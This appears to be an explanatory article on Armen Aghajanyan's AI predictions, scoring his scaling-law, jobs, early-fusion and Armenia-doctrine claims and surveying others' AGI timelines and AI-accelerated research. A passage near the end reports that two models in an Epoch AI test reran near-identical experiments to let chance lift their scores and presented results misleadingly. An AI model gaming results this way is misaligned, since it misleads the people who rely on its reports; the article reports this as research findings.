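# Armen Aghajanyan's public predictions about AI and AGI timelines

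## What Aghajanyan has said about when AGI will arrive

A search in December 2026 found no post, interview or article in which Armen Aghajanyan says when he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), though he may have done so. AGI means AI that matches people across most or all intellectual tasks, though definitions differ. Aghajanyan is a machine-learning researcher and the chief executive of Perceptron, a company in Bellevue, Washington, that builds AI for robots and other machines that act in the physical world. He posts on X as @ArmenAgha.

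Aghajanyan began programming at about 12, he told the Armenian site Itel.am. In high school he wrote a publication that led Misha Bilenko of Microsoft to offer him an internship. He then worked at a startup, studied part-time at university and joined an early language-model team. In 2018 he moved to Meta's AI research lab, where he worked on models that handle text and images together, including CM3Leon. Its successor, Chameleon, came in versions of 7 billion and 34 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on ten trillion tokens (small chunks of data) of mixed text and images, according to the smol.ai newsletter's page *Chameleon*. He and Akshat Shrivastava, another former Meta researcher, founded Perceptron in November 2024. The company spent 16 months on the method behind Mk1, its video-analysis model, according to VentureBeat's *Perceptron Mk1 shocks with highly performant video analysis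 AI model*. For another model, Isaac 0.5, Perceptron used 100,000 hours of robot experience and a million hours of general video so that the model can produce robot actions as well as text.

### What a usable timeline contains

In AI research, a timeline is a forecast of when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive. Many statements called timelines are too vague to check. A usable timeline defines the event, gives a date and a probability, and includes a resolution criterion, the observable fact that decides whether the forecast came true.

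Leaving out the probability makes a forecast ambiguous and hard to score. A researcher might see a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2030 and a 50 percent chance by 2045, her median forecast. One reporter could write that she thinks AGI is possible by 2030 and another that she expects it around 2045, and neither would be misquoting her. If 2030 passes without AGI, that barely counts against her forecast, but it counts heavily against one that gave a 90 percent chance by the same year.

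Someone other than Aghajanyan wrote on X that "AGI is coming in 2026, more likely than not", and a forum user copied the post into a thread called *Interesting tweet*. The poster added that AGI would come at most six months after the public launch of a model as capable as people would expect GPT-6 to be. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so the six months may have begun. Although the forecast includes a year and a probability, its wording doesn't settle whether Astra is as capable as people expected, or whether whatever appears by the deadline is AGI.

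### How the definition moves the date

In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on a podcast that AGI was already here. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI,’* reports that Huang was responding to an unusual test proposed by the host, Lex Fridman, which was whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. Fridman asked whether that might happen within five to 20 years. "I think it's now," Huang replied. "I think we've achieved AGI." He then pointed out that Fridman had not required the company to keep its value.

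Later in the same conversation, Huang put the odds that 100,000 of the AI agents then in fashion could build Nvidia at "zero percent". That is a much higher bar than any ordinary definition of AGI, since hardly any human being could build Nvidia either. The contrast is still useful because he was judging the same technology, and his answer went from "now" to no chance when the task changed.

Few researchers would accept either test, and the definitions they do use vary widely in what they require. Mark Gubrud, the graduate student who coined the term in 1997, meant systems that could be used in "essentially any phase of operations" that would normally need a human mind. Read literally, that includes factory work as well as office work. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" is a lower bar than "any",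 and how much manual work counts is open to argument. According to reporting that Kahn cites, OpenAI and Microsoft later agreed to define AGI as a technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. OpenAI had reportedly taken in $13 billion in revenue in 2025 and burned through $8 billion in cash. By that standard, AGI could be years away even if the models were very capable, and strong sales would bring it closer.

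Other definitions draw on psychology. In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind divided general intelligence into ten faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition, and proposed that an AI should at least match the median adult in every one. Current models have uneven abilities, so a system could far exceed most people at mathematics and still fail because it learned poorly from experience. Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had also used ten domains the year before, but compared AI with a well-educated adult, and scored OpenAI's GPT-5 at 57 percent. Both definitions concern mental abilities, so a system with no body could in principle meet them.

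Forecasts are much later when AGI is defined as covering all human work, including physical work. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *The case for AGI by 2030* cites a survey in which the median AI expert gave a 50% chance that AI would automate all human jobs by 2116. Those jobs would include roofing and nursing, which a machine that can only think could not do. The definition doesn't explain the whole ninety-year gap between Huang's "now" and 2116, because the surveyed experts and the head of a company that sells AI chips probably disagree about the technology too. But the two dates are not rival forecasts of "AGI", since they rely on different definitions of it.

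By September 2026 Huang was no longer using the test. After the release of GPT-6 Astra he said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. The society compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed. On ARC-AGI-3, where an AI has to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup and 99.9 percent with one that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. Six months earlier Kahn had said that the abilities this benchmark measures were at the frontier of AI research. ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, nevertheless warns against treating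 a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

Other tests would set a different threshold for AGI. The Coffee Test, which goes back to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, asks a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, so the machine needs a body. Nils Nilsson's Employment Test asks whether machines can do the jobs that people do for pay. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage picked ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. This works as a resolution criterion because the successes can be counted. With a year and a probability added, it would become a forecast that events could prove right or wrong.

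### The record on Aghajanyan

The search for an AGI forecast from Aghajanyan covered newsletters, forum threads, news reports and interviews, and combined his name and his handle with terms such as AGI, human-level, superintelligence, timelines and decade. He does appear in such sources. In his conversation with Itel.am, which seems to date from 2023, he talked about jobs, regulation and Armenia's shortage of computing power, but did not mention AGI. The smol.ai newsletter's page on *Chameleon* lists his name among its tags, in connection with Meta's models.

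At Yerevan State University in April 2026, Aghajanyan presented a doctrine for Armenia's use of AI. *What Does Technological Sovereignty Mean for a Small State Like Armenia?* (Tovmasyan, 2026) describes a five-year horizon for the doctrine, which is the time the policy would need to prove itself. The article does not discuss AGI, and the five years are not a forecast of when it will arrive.

His company, Perceptron, has come closer to the subject than he has. In its announcement of Mk1, it described a problem that requires perception, reasoning and action in one closed loop under real-world conditions, and wrote, "Solve that and every other physical AI problem becomes tractable." This is a large claim, but it covers only physical AI and gives no year and no test for when the problem is solved. A company's launch material is also weak evidence of what its chief executive expects.

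These findings don't rule out that he gave a date. Search engines can see only a small part of what users post on X, and the search could not cover X itself. People also delete posts. Replies are especially hard to find, and a researcher might offer a casual guess about AGI in a reply to somebody else's argument. The forecast in *Interesting tweet* is easy to find today because a reader copied it to a forum, which rarely happens to a one-line answer deep in a thread. A remark on a podcast or conference panel can also be hard to find if nobody transcribes it.

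An empty search of this kind is only weak evidence that Aghajanyan never posted a date for AGI, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that before the search there was a 50 percent chance that he had posted one, and that the search had a 30 percent chance of finding such a post. The chance that he posted a date and the search missed it is 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.35, and the chance that he never posted one is 0.5. After the search finds nothing, the probability that a post exists is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.5), or about 41 percent. If the search had a 90 percent chance of finding such a post, the probability would fall to about 9 percent, but a search that thorough would need something close to his complete posting history.

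Secondhand claims about Aghajanyan's timeline deserve no weight unless they can be traced to his own words, because paraphrase can change a forecast. In *The case for AGI by 2030*, a contributor recalls Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicting on a podcast something that "sure sounded a lot like AGI" within two or three years. The contributor chose that label, and only the recording can show what Amodei described, how sure he was and whether he would have called it AGI. A claim that Aghajanyan "expects AGI by" some year would need a link, an archived copy or at least a dated screenshot, with enough of the surrounding thread to show what he meant by AGI.

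If Aghajanyan has not publicly predicted when AGI will arrive, that doesn't show what he expects. Kahn notes that some computer scientists avoid the term AGI because they consider it undefined and unmeasurable. Such a researcher might hold firm views about what AI will do in five years without ever putting a date on AGI. His career is no better a guide, because someone might well start a company that trains models for robots whether they expect AGI in three years or thirty.

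## His other predictions about AI and how they have turned out

No AGI date from Aghajanyan has turned up, but he has made other claims about AI that can be at least partly checked against later events. The most precise is a formula for how a model's error falls as the model grows, which he and his co-authors tested by training a large model. His later remarks about jobs, model design and Armenia's economy are less precise, so deciding whether they came true takes more judgment.

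### A scaling law for mixed data

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from the model's size and the amount of training data. Most early scaling laws covered one kind of data at a time. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (January 2023), Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues studied single models that learn from two kinds at once. They ran more than 250 experiments over two months on 768 graphics chips, using text, images, captioned images, speech, transcribed speech, code and molecules.

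They started from a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues had published in 2022 for a single kind of data:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts tokens. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited data. The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. Researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β to their experiments, and the values differ a good deal between kinds of data. By the 2023 estimates, making a model ten times larger cuts the second term by 57 percent for code, but by only 34 percent for text and 26 percent for images.

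For a model that gets half its tokens from each of two kinds of data, the group proposed this:

L(N, D₁, D₂) = ½ [L(N, D₁) + L(N, D₂)] − C + A′ / N^α′ + B′ / (D₁ + D₂)^β′

D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of tokens of each kind. The first part averages the losses of two separate models, each trained on one kind of data. C is the most that training on both kinds can lower the loss because of the information they share. The last two terms are the loss added by making them share a model, and A′, B′, α′ and β′ are new constants for each pair. The two kinds of data compete when the added loss is larger than C, because the joint model then does worse than the two separate ones. If C is larger, the joint model does better, which the group called synergy. C stays fixed while the added loss shrinks with scale, so any pair with a positive C should stop competing once the model and the dataset are large enough.

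The group tested this prediction by training a larger model. They had fitted the formula to models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, and used it to calculate that the training run needing the least compute for speech and text to stop competing would have 28.35 billion parameters and 45.12 billion tokens. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, slightly past the predicted point to allow for error, and compared it with speech-only and text-only models of the same size. The joint model did better than the average of the other two, as the formula had predicted.

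This is good evidence for the law, since the test model was more than four times larger than any model used to fit it. But it doesn't show that the crossover lies at 28 billion parameters, because the next-largest model in the comparison had only 2.7 billion. The group also tested only one of the seven pairs it had fitted the formula for.

The 2023 formula has one value of C for each pair, so it can't show whether one kind of data gains at the other's expense. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) reports 268 experiments with text, images and audio, and gives a law with separate terms for each direction. Luke Zettlemoyer worked on both papers. Images strongly interfered with learning audio, while audio did almost no harm to learning text or images. Repeating the same images or audio more than about twice brought little further benefit. In three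 larger or differently mixed training runs not used to fit the law, eight of nine predicted losses came within 2.6 percent of the measured ones.

The two laws also give different predictions for very large models. In the 2026 version, other data can raise or lower the effective number of parameters and tokens for a given kind of data. If it lowers both, more scale reduces the harm but never turns it into a benefit, whereas the 2023 formula allows competition to become synergy. The 2026 experiments can't settle this, because their largest model had 12.6 billion parameters, well below the crossover that Aghajanyan's group predicted for speech and text.

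Neither formula contains a variable for time. Training a model takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the 30-billion-parameter run needed about 9 × 10²¹. Hardware that performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would finish it in 104 days, and hardware a hundred times faster would need 25 hours. A larger hardware budget would therefore finish the training sooner without changing the predicted loss.

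To get an AGI date from such a law, a forecaster would have to assume how fast spending will grow and how much fresh data will be available. They would also have to choose a loss that amounts to AGI, which is much harder. Loss measures how well a model predicts tokens from a particular dataset. Nobody knows what value, if any, would mean a model could do all of a person's intellectual work, so two people could accept the same scaling law and arrive at dates decades apart.

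### Jobs and regulation

In his interview with Itel.am, Aghajanyan shifted from discussing models to discussing work. The interview probably appeared in autumn 2023. He said he had been at Meta for almost five years, which suggests that year, and the site's article numbers place the interview soon after one that Grigoryan (2023) published on August 7.

He said that "even GPT4 has the capability to remove part of the workforce", and listed this among the scary things he expected in the next couple of years. He predicted that most service work would disappear "very soon", leaving a population without jobs. He worried that Armenia's technology industry might grow by selling services, as India's had, just as AI became able to provide them. He wanted the country to move into research-heavy fields such as machine learning and biotechnology instead.

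He gave no figures, but "a couple of years" from autumn 2023 ends in late 2025, and "very soon" can hardly mean much later. If he was right, Armenia should have lost a large share of its service jobs by now.

As a claim about service work in general, the prediction was wrong on timing, since the national figures don't show the change he predicted. Unemployment fell from 13.3 percent in 2024 to 11.8 percent in 2025, and the number of employees was 22.4 percent higher than in 2021, according to JAMnews' *Armenia's labour market trends*. Trade and education, both service sectors, were still among the largest employers. Alpha News' *Armenia's labor market* (2026), which draws on a review by the Eurasian Development Bank, puts the employment rate at about 52 percent in 2025, up from 48 percent in 2019.

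He may have meant mainly the technology services that Armenian firms sell abroad, but that industry had not disappeared either. *Armenia's Tech Sector in 2025* (Manukyan, 2025) reports that the wider technology sector had a turnover of $2.3 billion in 2024, about 7 percent of the country's economic output. Emerging Europe's *IT sector in focus* puts exports of information and communication services at 4.58 percent of output, almost twice the average of the countries it compares.

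He was right, though, about the source of the danger. *Armenia's Tech Labor Market Faces a Triple Shock* (Toroyan, 2026) describes an industry that long relied on outsourced services, foreign clients and relatively cheap skilled labor. AI is now changing whom its firms hire and what skills they look for. But a worldwide slowdown in venture capital and the effects of the war in Ukraine are also putting pressure on these firms, so a fall in hiring can't be attributed to AI alone. The war had earlier boosted the industry, when Russian technology workers moved to Armenia, and that growth could have hidden job losses caused by AI.

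Aghajanyan's remark about GPT-4 concerned what AI could do, not how many people would lose their jobs. If AI can take over 40 percent of the work of a company's ten support agents, the company could dismiss four of them. It could also keep all ten and handle two-thirds more requests, or change nothing because checking the AI's answers takes too long. AI has the same ability in each case, but only the first option cuts jobs. Jobs can also disappear in one industry while total employment grows. The World Economic Forum projects that 92 million existing jobs may disappear by 2030 while 170 million new ones appear, according to AGBU's *Jobs of Tomorrow, Today*. Armenia's rising employment is therefore evidence against his prediction of mass job loss, but it is little evidence of whether GPT-4 could have done some of the work.

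He also told Itel.am that "Regulations are not going to work," because a founder would choose a country whose laws protected the company from losses. He praised Israel and Japan for what he described as rules that let developers train on any data they liked. This prediction can't be scored because he did not say which regulations he meant or what they would have to achieve to work. His view that "progress can't be stopped" suggests he doesn't expect laws to delay AGI by much, but it doesn't indicate how long AGI would take without any delay.

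### Early fusion and GPT-4o

On May 13, 2024, OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and audio together. Within about a day, Aghajanyan wrote on X that he firmly believed that in "~2 months" there would be enough open-source knowledge for people "to start pre-training their own gpt4o-like models", according to AI News. He added that his team was working hard to make it happen. Later that week he announced Chameleon.

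Chameleon uses early fusion, which means training one model from the start on text, images and other data in a shared form, a sequence of tokens, instead of joining separate models later. In his 2023 experiments, each image became 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192, and the model learned to predict them just as it predicted pieces of words. The Decoder's *Meta's Chameleon AI model blends text and images* reports that he described Chameleon as only the beginning of Meta's effort to share what it knew about the next paradigm of scale, and said early-fusion models were the future. The team argued that a model with separate components for each kind of input can't learn to reason over text and images jointly.

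His two-month deadline fell in mid-July 2024. By then Meta had published a paper on Chameleon's design and training, and in June it released the models for research. The Tom's Guide article *Meta just dropped an open source GPT-4o style model* notes that the released version could produce only text, although the original could also generate images. Chameleon had no audio either, so the release fell well short of an open GPT-4o.

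But he had predicted only that people would know enough to start training something like GPT-4o, not that an open version would exist. That is a low bar, and open developers may already have been close to it. The issue of AI News that carried his post also included a reminder from the researcher Nathan Lambert that the research institute AI2 had built a model the year before that could take in and produce text, images and audio. Read generously, the forecast came true.

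If "enough knowledge" means knowing reliably how much of each kind of data to mix and how much each will interfere with the others, he was much too early. More than two years later, Khandelwal and colleagues still described the scientific understanding of those mixtures as "largely absent or gatekept".

Open developers did catch up with GPT-4o quickly. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), on July 23, 2024, ten weeks after GPT-4o. Both models score 128 on the general capability index of the research group Epoch AI. The Llama model worked only with text, so it matched GPT-4o's score without early fusion. This supports Aghajanyan's optimism about open models but weakens the case that early fusion was the way to catch up.

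His broader claim about the direction of the field has held up better. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta's next model family, Llama 4, would be "natively multimodal" (quoted in Willison 2025). Khandelwal and colleagues describe frontier models, the most capable general models of their time, as increasingly trained on several kinds of data together. There are exceptions, such as the open-weight models described in OpenAI's *gpt oss*, which the company trained on trillions of text-only tokens with a focus on science, mathematics and programming.

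It is harder to say whether early fusion became a new "paradigm of scale." The phrase suggests that combining kinds of data would itself be a major source of progress, as adding more text had been. Wide adoption doesn't prove this, because companies also have a commercial reason to build models that process images and audio. The interference between images and text in the 2026 experiments is a reason for doubt, at least at the sizes Khandelwal's group tested.

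### The doctrine for Armenia

Aghajanyan based the doctrine he presented in Yerevan in April 2026 on frontier models becoming more expensive to train but cheaper to use. Armenia has few engineers, little public money and limited electricity, so he argued that it should not try to build its own ChatGPT. He said it should rent frontier models for the hardest tasks, run open-weight models locally where it needs more control, and concentrate its own development work on AI that acts in the physical world.

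According to Tovmasyan, the doctrine assumes that AI will let the same workforce do about 1.25 to 1.6 times as much. Aghajanyan said the gain could feel "closer to 10 than 1.25" in some areas, especially government decision-making.

Tovmasyan does not say how quickly the gain would come. Spread evenly over the doctrine's five years, it would be about 4.6 to 9.9 percent a year. Alpha News reports that Armenia's economy has recently grown about 8 percent a year, but part of that came from more people working. The JAMnews figure implies that the number of employees has risen about 5 percent a year since 2021, which would leave about 3 percent for growth in output per employee. This is a rough estimate, because the two sources cover different periods and some of the new employees may previously have worked off the books. Even so, growth at the bottom of Aghajanyan's range would be markedly faster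 than this, and growth at the top would be roughly three times as fast.

The five-year test also requires that by 2031 Armenia be able to keep functioning, with more output per worker, even if a major AI supplier disappeared, no new open-weight model came out for a year and the geopolitical situation changed. Important work in law, healthcare or public administration should be able to move to a different model within about 90 days. Eight months after the speech it is too early to judge any of this, but one earlier plan has made progress. In 2023 Aghajanyan complained that one of his interns had more graphics chips than all of Armenia, and said he hoped to help raise money for computing there. He later helped draft the original proposal for Yerevan State University's supercomputing project, which now has 64 Nvidia H100 chips.

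The doctrine might seem to suggest a long AGI timeline. A gain of 25 to 60 percent per worker would look strangely small if AGI arrived by 2031, because much office work might then need no workers at all. A government expecting that would presumably plan for unemployment or for sharing out the proceeds. In 2023 Aghajanyan spoke of a population without jobs, and he now speaks of workers who get more done, which also seems to suggest a long timeline.

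Higher output per worker and fewer jobs can follow from the same technology, so the contrast is smaller than it looks. At 1.25 times the output per worker, a country could produce as much as before with 20 percent fewer people, and at 1.6 times with 37.5 percent fewer. The doctrine proposes using the gain to produce more. In 2023 he was predicting what would happen to Armenia if it stayed with service work, while in 2026 he was recommending what it should do.

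The multiplier may also reflect how quickly organizations can change, rather than what AI will be able to do. Aghajanyan told Tovmasyan that the real challenge was organizational, so he might expect very capable models and still assume that Armenian institutions would turn only a fraction of that capability into output within five years.

Above all, the doctrine has to remain workable under several futures, including ones in which open-weight models improve and ones in which frontier models stay ahead, so recommending it does not amount to predicting any one of them. Someone who put the chance of AGI by 2031 at 40 percent could still recommend it, because Armenia would need working institutions and reliable access to AI if AGI did not arrive by then, and probably in many cases if it did. Tovmasyan's account includes no future in which AI replaces most workers. He may consider that unlikely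 within five years, but his subject was how a small country can avoid depending on foreign suppliers, which is reason enough to leave it out.

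## How other researchers date AGI and what has happened since

Published forecasts of AGI and related milestones range from early 2027 to never, partly because forecasters are predicting different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts that a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting world events) made in April and May 2026. The most recent forecast below comes from the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal figures on research automation. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his post in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

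| Who | Event | Date or probability | When stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz | Near-full automation of Anthropic's AI research | Plausibly by the end of 2027 | November 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | "Powerful AI," smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields | Perhaps one to two years away, perhaps considerably longer | January 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AI with all the cognitive abilities people have | 50% by the end of the decade | January 2026 |
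| Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta | Human-level AI | Several years to a decade, possibly much longer | October 2024 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 | April–May 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 | April–May 2026 |
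| Tim Dettmers, Carnegie Mellon University | AI that can do everything people can, including physical work | Will not happen | December 2025 |

Amodei gave his estimate in the essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Hassabis at Davos, LeCun on X and Dettmers in the essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. Only Todd's forecast is recent enough to reflect the events of autumn 2026, and LeCun's is more than two years old.

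The panel's median dates assume that AGI arrives this century. The experts' median estimate of the chance of that is 80 percent. If it does arrive, their medians give a 25 percent chance by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives an overall chance of 20 percent by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050. If the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50 percent only around 2057. This is a rough figure because it combines medians from separate questions. For AGI to count as having arrived, more than half the panel must agree that such a system exists, and it must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as the human labor it replaces. A laboratory could therefore have a system that met the performance standard years earlier.

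According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026*, forecasters moved their AGI dates earlier in 2023 and 2024 and later in 2025, when only Todd moved his earlier. Everyone in that collection who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date. Amodei wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. By January 2026, his earliest date was about a year later.

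The AI Futures Project went through a similar cycle. Its *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, has AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the same transition would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, without accounting for slower growth in computing power and staff. They raised the figure to about 75 percent in July, and the project shortened its timelines slightly in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

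### How earlier forecasts fared

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

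Todd himself greatly underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030, and he was more bullish than most of the panel. AI had already reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and reached 94 percent by September 2026. He says he made two mistakes. He had set many of his forecasts about halfway between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one that followed, and progress stayed on the faster one. He had also thought in percentage points rather than on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big as one from 10 to 20.

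Researchers were even further off about unsolved mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given such a result a 7 percent chance by December 2027.

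*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), by AI Forecast Ledger, gives the optimists a much worse record. By August 2026, it had settled five prominent predictions, and only the prediction that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The misses included Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. These results are compatible with Todd's. The Ledger collects the most attention-grabbing claims and marks each as a hit or a miss, so a prediction that comes true six months late counts as a miss, whereas Todd looked at the size and direction of the errors.

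His results are a reason to move late AGI dates earlier, particularly those of the panel, whose members answered before the summer. But the biggest surprises came in mathematics, where answers can often be checked, and most professional work is harder to grade. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch AI staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. AI had failed every task in an earlier attempt by an Epoch researcher to automate his own job, so the improvement was fast. Still, an employee who met two-thirds of the requirements would hardly rank at the 90th percentile, as the panel's definition requires. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

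### Scaling and the limits of hardware

The oldest argument for an early date is that models keep improving as developers give them more computing power and data. According to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, models could advance as drastically by the end of the decade as they did from GPT-2's rudimentary text to GPT-4's problem solving. That depends partly on developers' willingness to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, which looks less doubtful now that OpenAI and Anthropic have substantial revenue. By Todd's count, their combined revenue reached $100 billion a year in July 2026. The four sources of progress Todd listed in early 2025 have also kept working: training on existing data, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better software around the model.

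Dettmers objects on physical grounds, arguing in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) that moving data limits progress. A computer stores a model's parameters in memory and must bring them to the processor before it can calculate with them. If the processor gets faster but the memory does not, the processor spends more of its time waiting for data. Engineers call this the von Neumann bottleneck.

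His opponent in that debate, Dan Fu of Together AI, replied that developers waste much of the hardware they already have. According to Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen*, leading training runs often use only about 20 percent of their chips' theoretical capacity, and running finished models often uses less than 10 percent. Raising training use from 20 percent to 60 would triple the useful work per chip, but even perfect use would give only a fivefold improvement.

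Dettmers has since worked on loosening the constraint. *dlab Open Source Week* (Dettmers, 2026) describes software that stores a model with 1.5 bits per parameter instead of 16, so the model needs about a tenth of the memory and the machine has far less data to move. He also writes that AI agents have cut a year of engineering and experiments to weeks, sometimes days. The software shows how much more efficient models can become on hardware that has stopped improving quickly. This doesn't contradict his AGI forecast, because he requires AGI to do physical work too, and making a finished model cheaper to run does not remove the cost of training a better one.

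### AI that speeds up AI research

The earliest AGI dates rest on the argument that if AI can do the work of AI researchers, each generation of models could help produce the next one sooner. The best public evidence for this comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

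Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the doubled pace of progress to estimate how much faster researchers must be working. Capabilities grow through larger training runs and better methods, and the two growth rates add up. If each contributed half of the earlier progress and training runs keep growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. If methods contributed two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

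Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes they matter about equally:

speed of improving methods ∝ labor^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute stays the same, labor must therefore increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises the estimate to about tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

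That conclusion depends heavily on where the extra speed comes from. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that when a company's researchers become faster, it has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments. He uses a similar equation with exponents of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute. Under that equation, doubling progress takes about 3.5 times as much labor if compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if compute doubles too. He estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. A feedback loop that needs new data centers in each cycle would be slower than one that relies mainly on better software.

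The doubling is also uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other laboratories. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which counts against Dettmers, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR acknowledges in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the finding on trust.

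Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that Epoch AI tested whether models could do a whole research project without help. Epoch gave 3,000 hours of GPU time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a new training method. It compared their results with a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after an adjustment for slower training. Fable 5's method did not help at all.

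Both models also reran nearly identical experiments, which let chance improve their scores, and presented the results misleadingly. If runs vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five will on average score about 1.2 points above a typical run, even if the method has no effect. Newer models that already knew the human method still failed to match it fully, so carrying out ideas was a problem as well as finding them.

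This was a test of one invention, and Owen and Bye say that progress has been exceptionally fast. It is also compatible with METR's finding, because Anthropic's staff have stronger internal models and can supply the ideas and catch the mistakes themselves. In June Anthropic said that humans made a single-digit percentage of decisions about research direction, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. But that small share can include the most important decisions. People still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, released on November 30. AI would have to become good at those tasks too for the acceleration to compound as Cotra describes.

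Google DeepMind has made statements that seem to conflict about whether AI is speeding up its progress. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In an interview that appeared on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. Both statements could be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI might do a growing share of the research while the overall pace stays the same. An executive's remarks in an interview are also weaker evidence than a measured trend.

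### Learning from experience and physical skill

LeCun has long argued that making language models bigger will not produce human-level AI, because they learn mostly from text and lack the understanding of the world that animals get through their senses. A related objection is that models don't get better at a job over months, as a new employee does, because they normally start each task with the same parameters they had after training.

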